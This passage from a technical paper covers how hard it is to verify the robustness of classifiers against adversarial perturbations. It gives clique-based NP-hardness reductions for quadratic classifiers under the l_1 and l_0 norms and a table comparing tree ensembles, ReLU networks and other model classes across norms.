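Quadratic classifiers are hard to verify under l_1, as they are under l_infinity. Since l_1 also gives the features a shared budget, a shared budget is not what makes the l_2 case easy. To see why l_1 is hard, let the score be a constant minus the sum of x_i x_j over the edges of a graph, with ε = 1. An l_1 attacker does best with positive changes that add up to 1. If two of the changed features belong to vertices without an edge between them, the attacker can move the whole change from one to the other without raising the score, because the sum is linear in the amount moved. Repeating this leaves changes only on a clique, and spreading the budget evenly over its k vertices makes the sum (1 − 1/k)/2. The worst score therefore determines the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find. Motzkin and Straus proved this relation between the sum and the largest clique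 in 1965.

A similar reduction works under l_0. If the attacker may change K features by any amount, the score can be 1 + tΣx_j² − 2Σx_i x_j, where the second sum is over the edges and t = K − 1 − 1/(K + 1). Setting the features of a K-vertex clique to the same large value makes the score negative. If no such clique exists, any K vertices include two that are not joined by an edge. The largest adjacency eigenvalue of the subgraph on those K vertices is then below t, so the score stays positive.

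### Model classes and norms compared

The table covers exact verification in the worst case. Under l_0, the number of permitted changes is part of the problem. The l_1 and l_2 entries extend to every finite p above zero for single trees, stumps, boosted large-spread ensembles, deeper trees and ReLU networks. For majority votes, they extend to whole-number p. For convex networks, the l_1 entry also holds for p below 1, and the l_2 entry holds for every finite p above 1. The arguments for quadratic classifiers do not settle other values of p.

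| Model | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | dual-norm formula; for l_0, any feature with a non-zero weight is enough |
| Single decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | Chen and colleagues for l_infinity, Wang and colleagues for the rest |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial | Andriushchenko and Hein for l_infinity, Wang and colleagues for the rest |
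| Large-spread trees, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | Calzavara and colleagues |
| Large-spread trees, boosted | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial | Calzavara and colleagues; for l_0, the size of their knapsack table |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | 3-SAT encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues |
| ReLU network | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | Katz and colleagues for l_infinity, the 3-SAT network above for the rest |
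| Convex network with one hidden layer, attacker raises the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | one change to any feature in use for l_0, corners for l_1, Shenmaier for l_2, maximum cut for l_infinity |
| Quadratic classifier | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard | clique for l_0, Motzkin and Straus for l_1, trust-region problem for l_2, Awasthi and colleagues for l_infinity |
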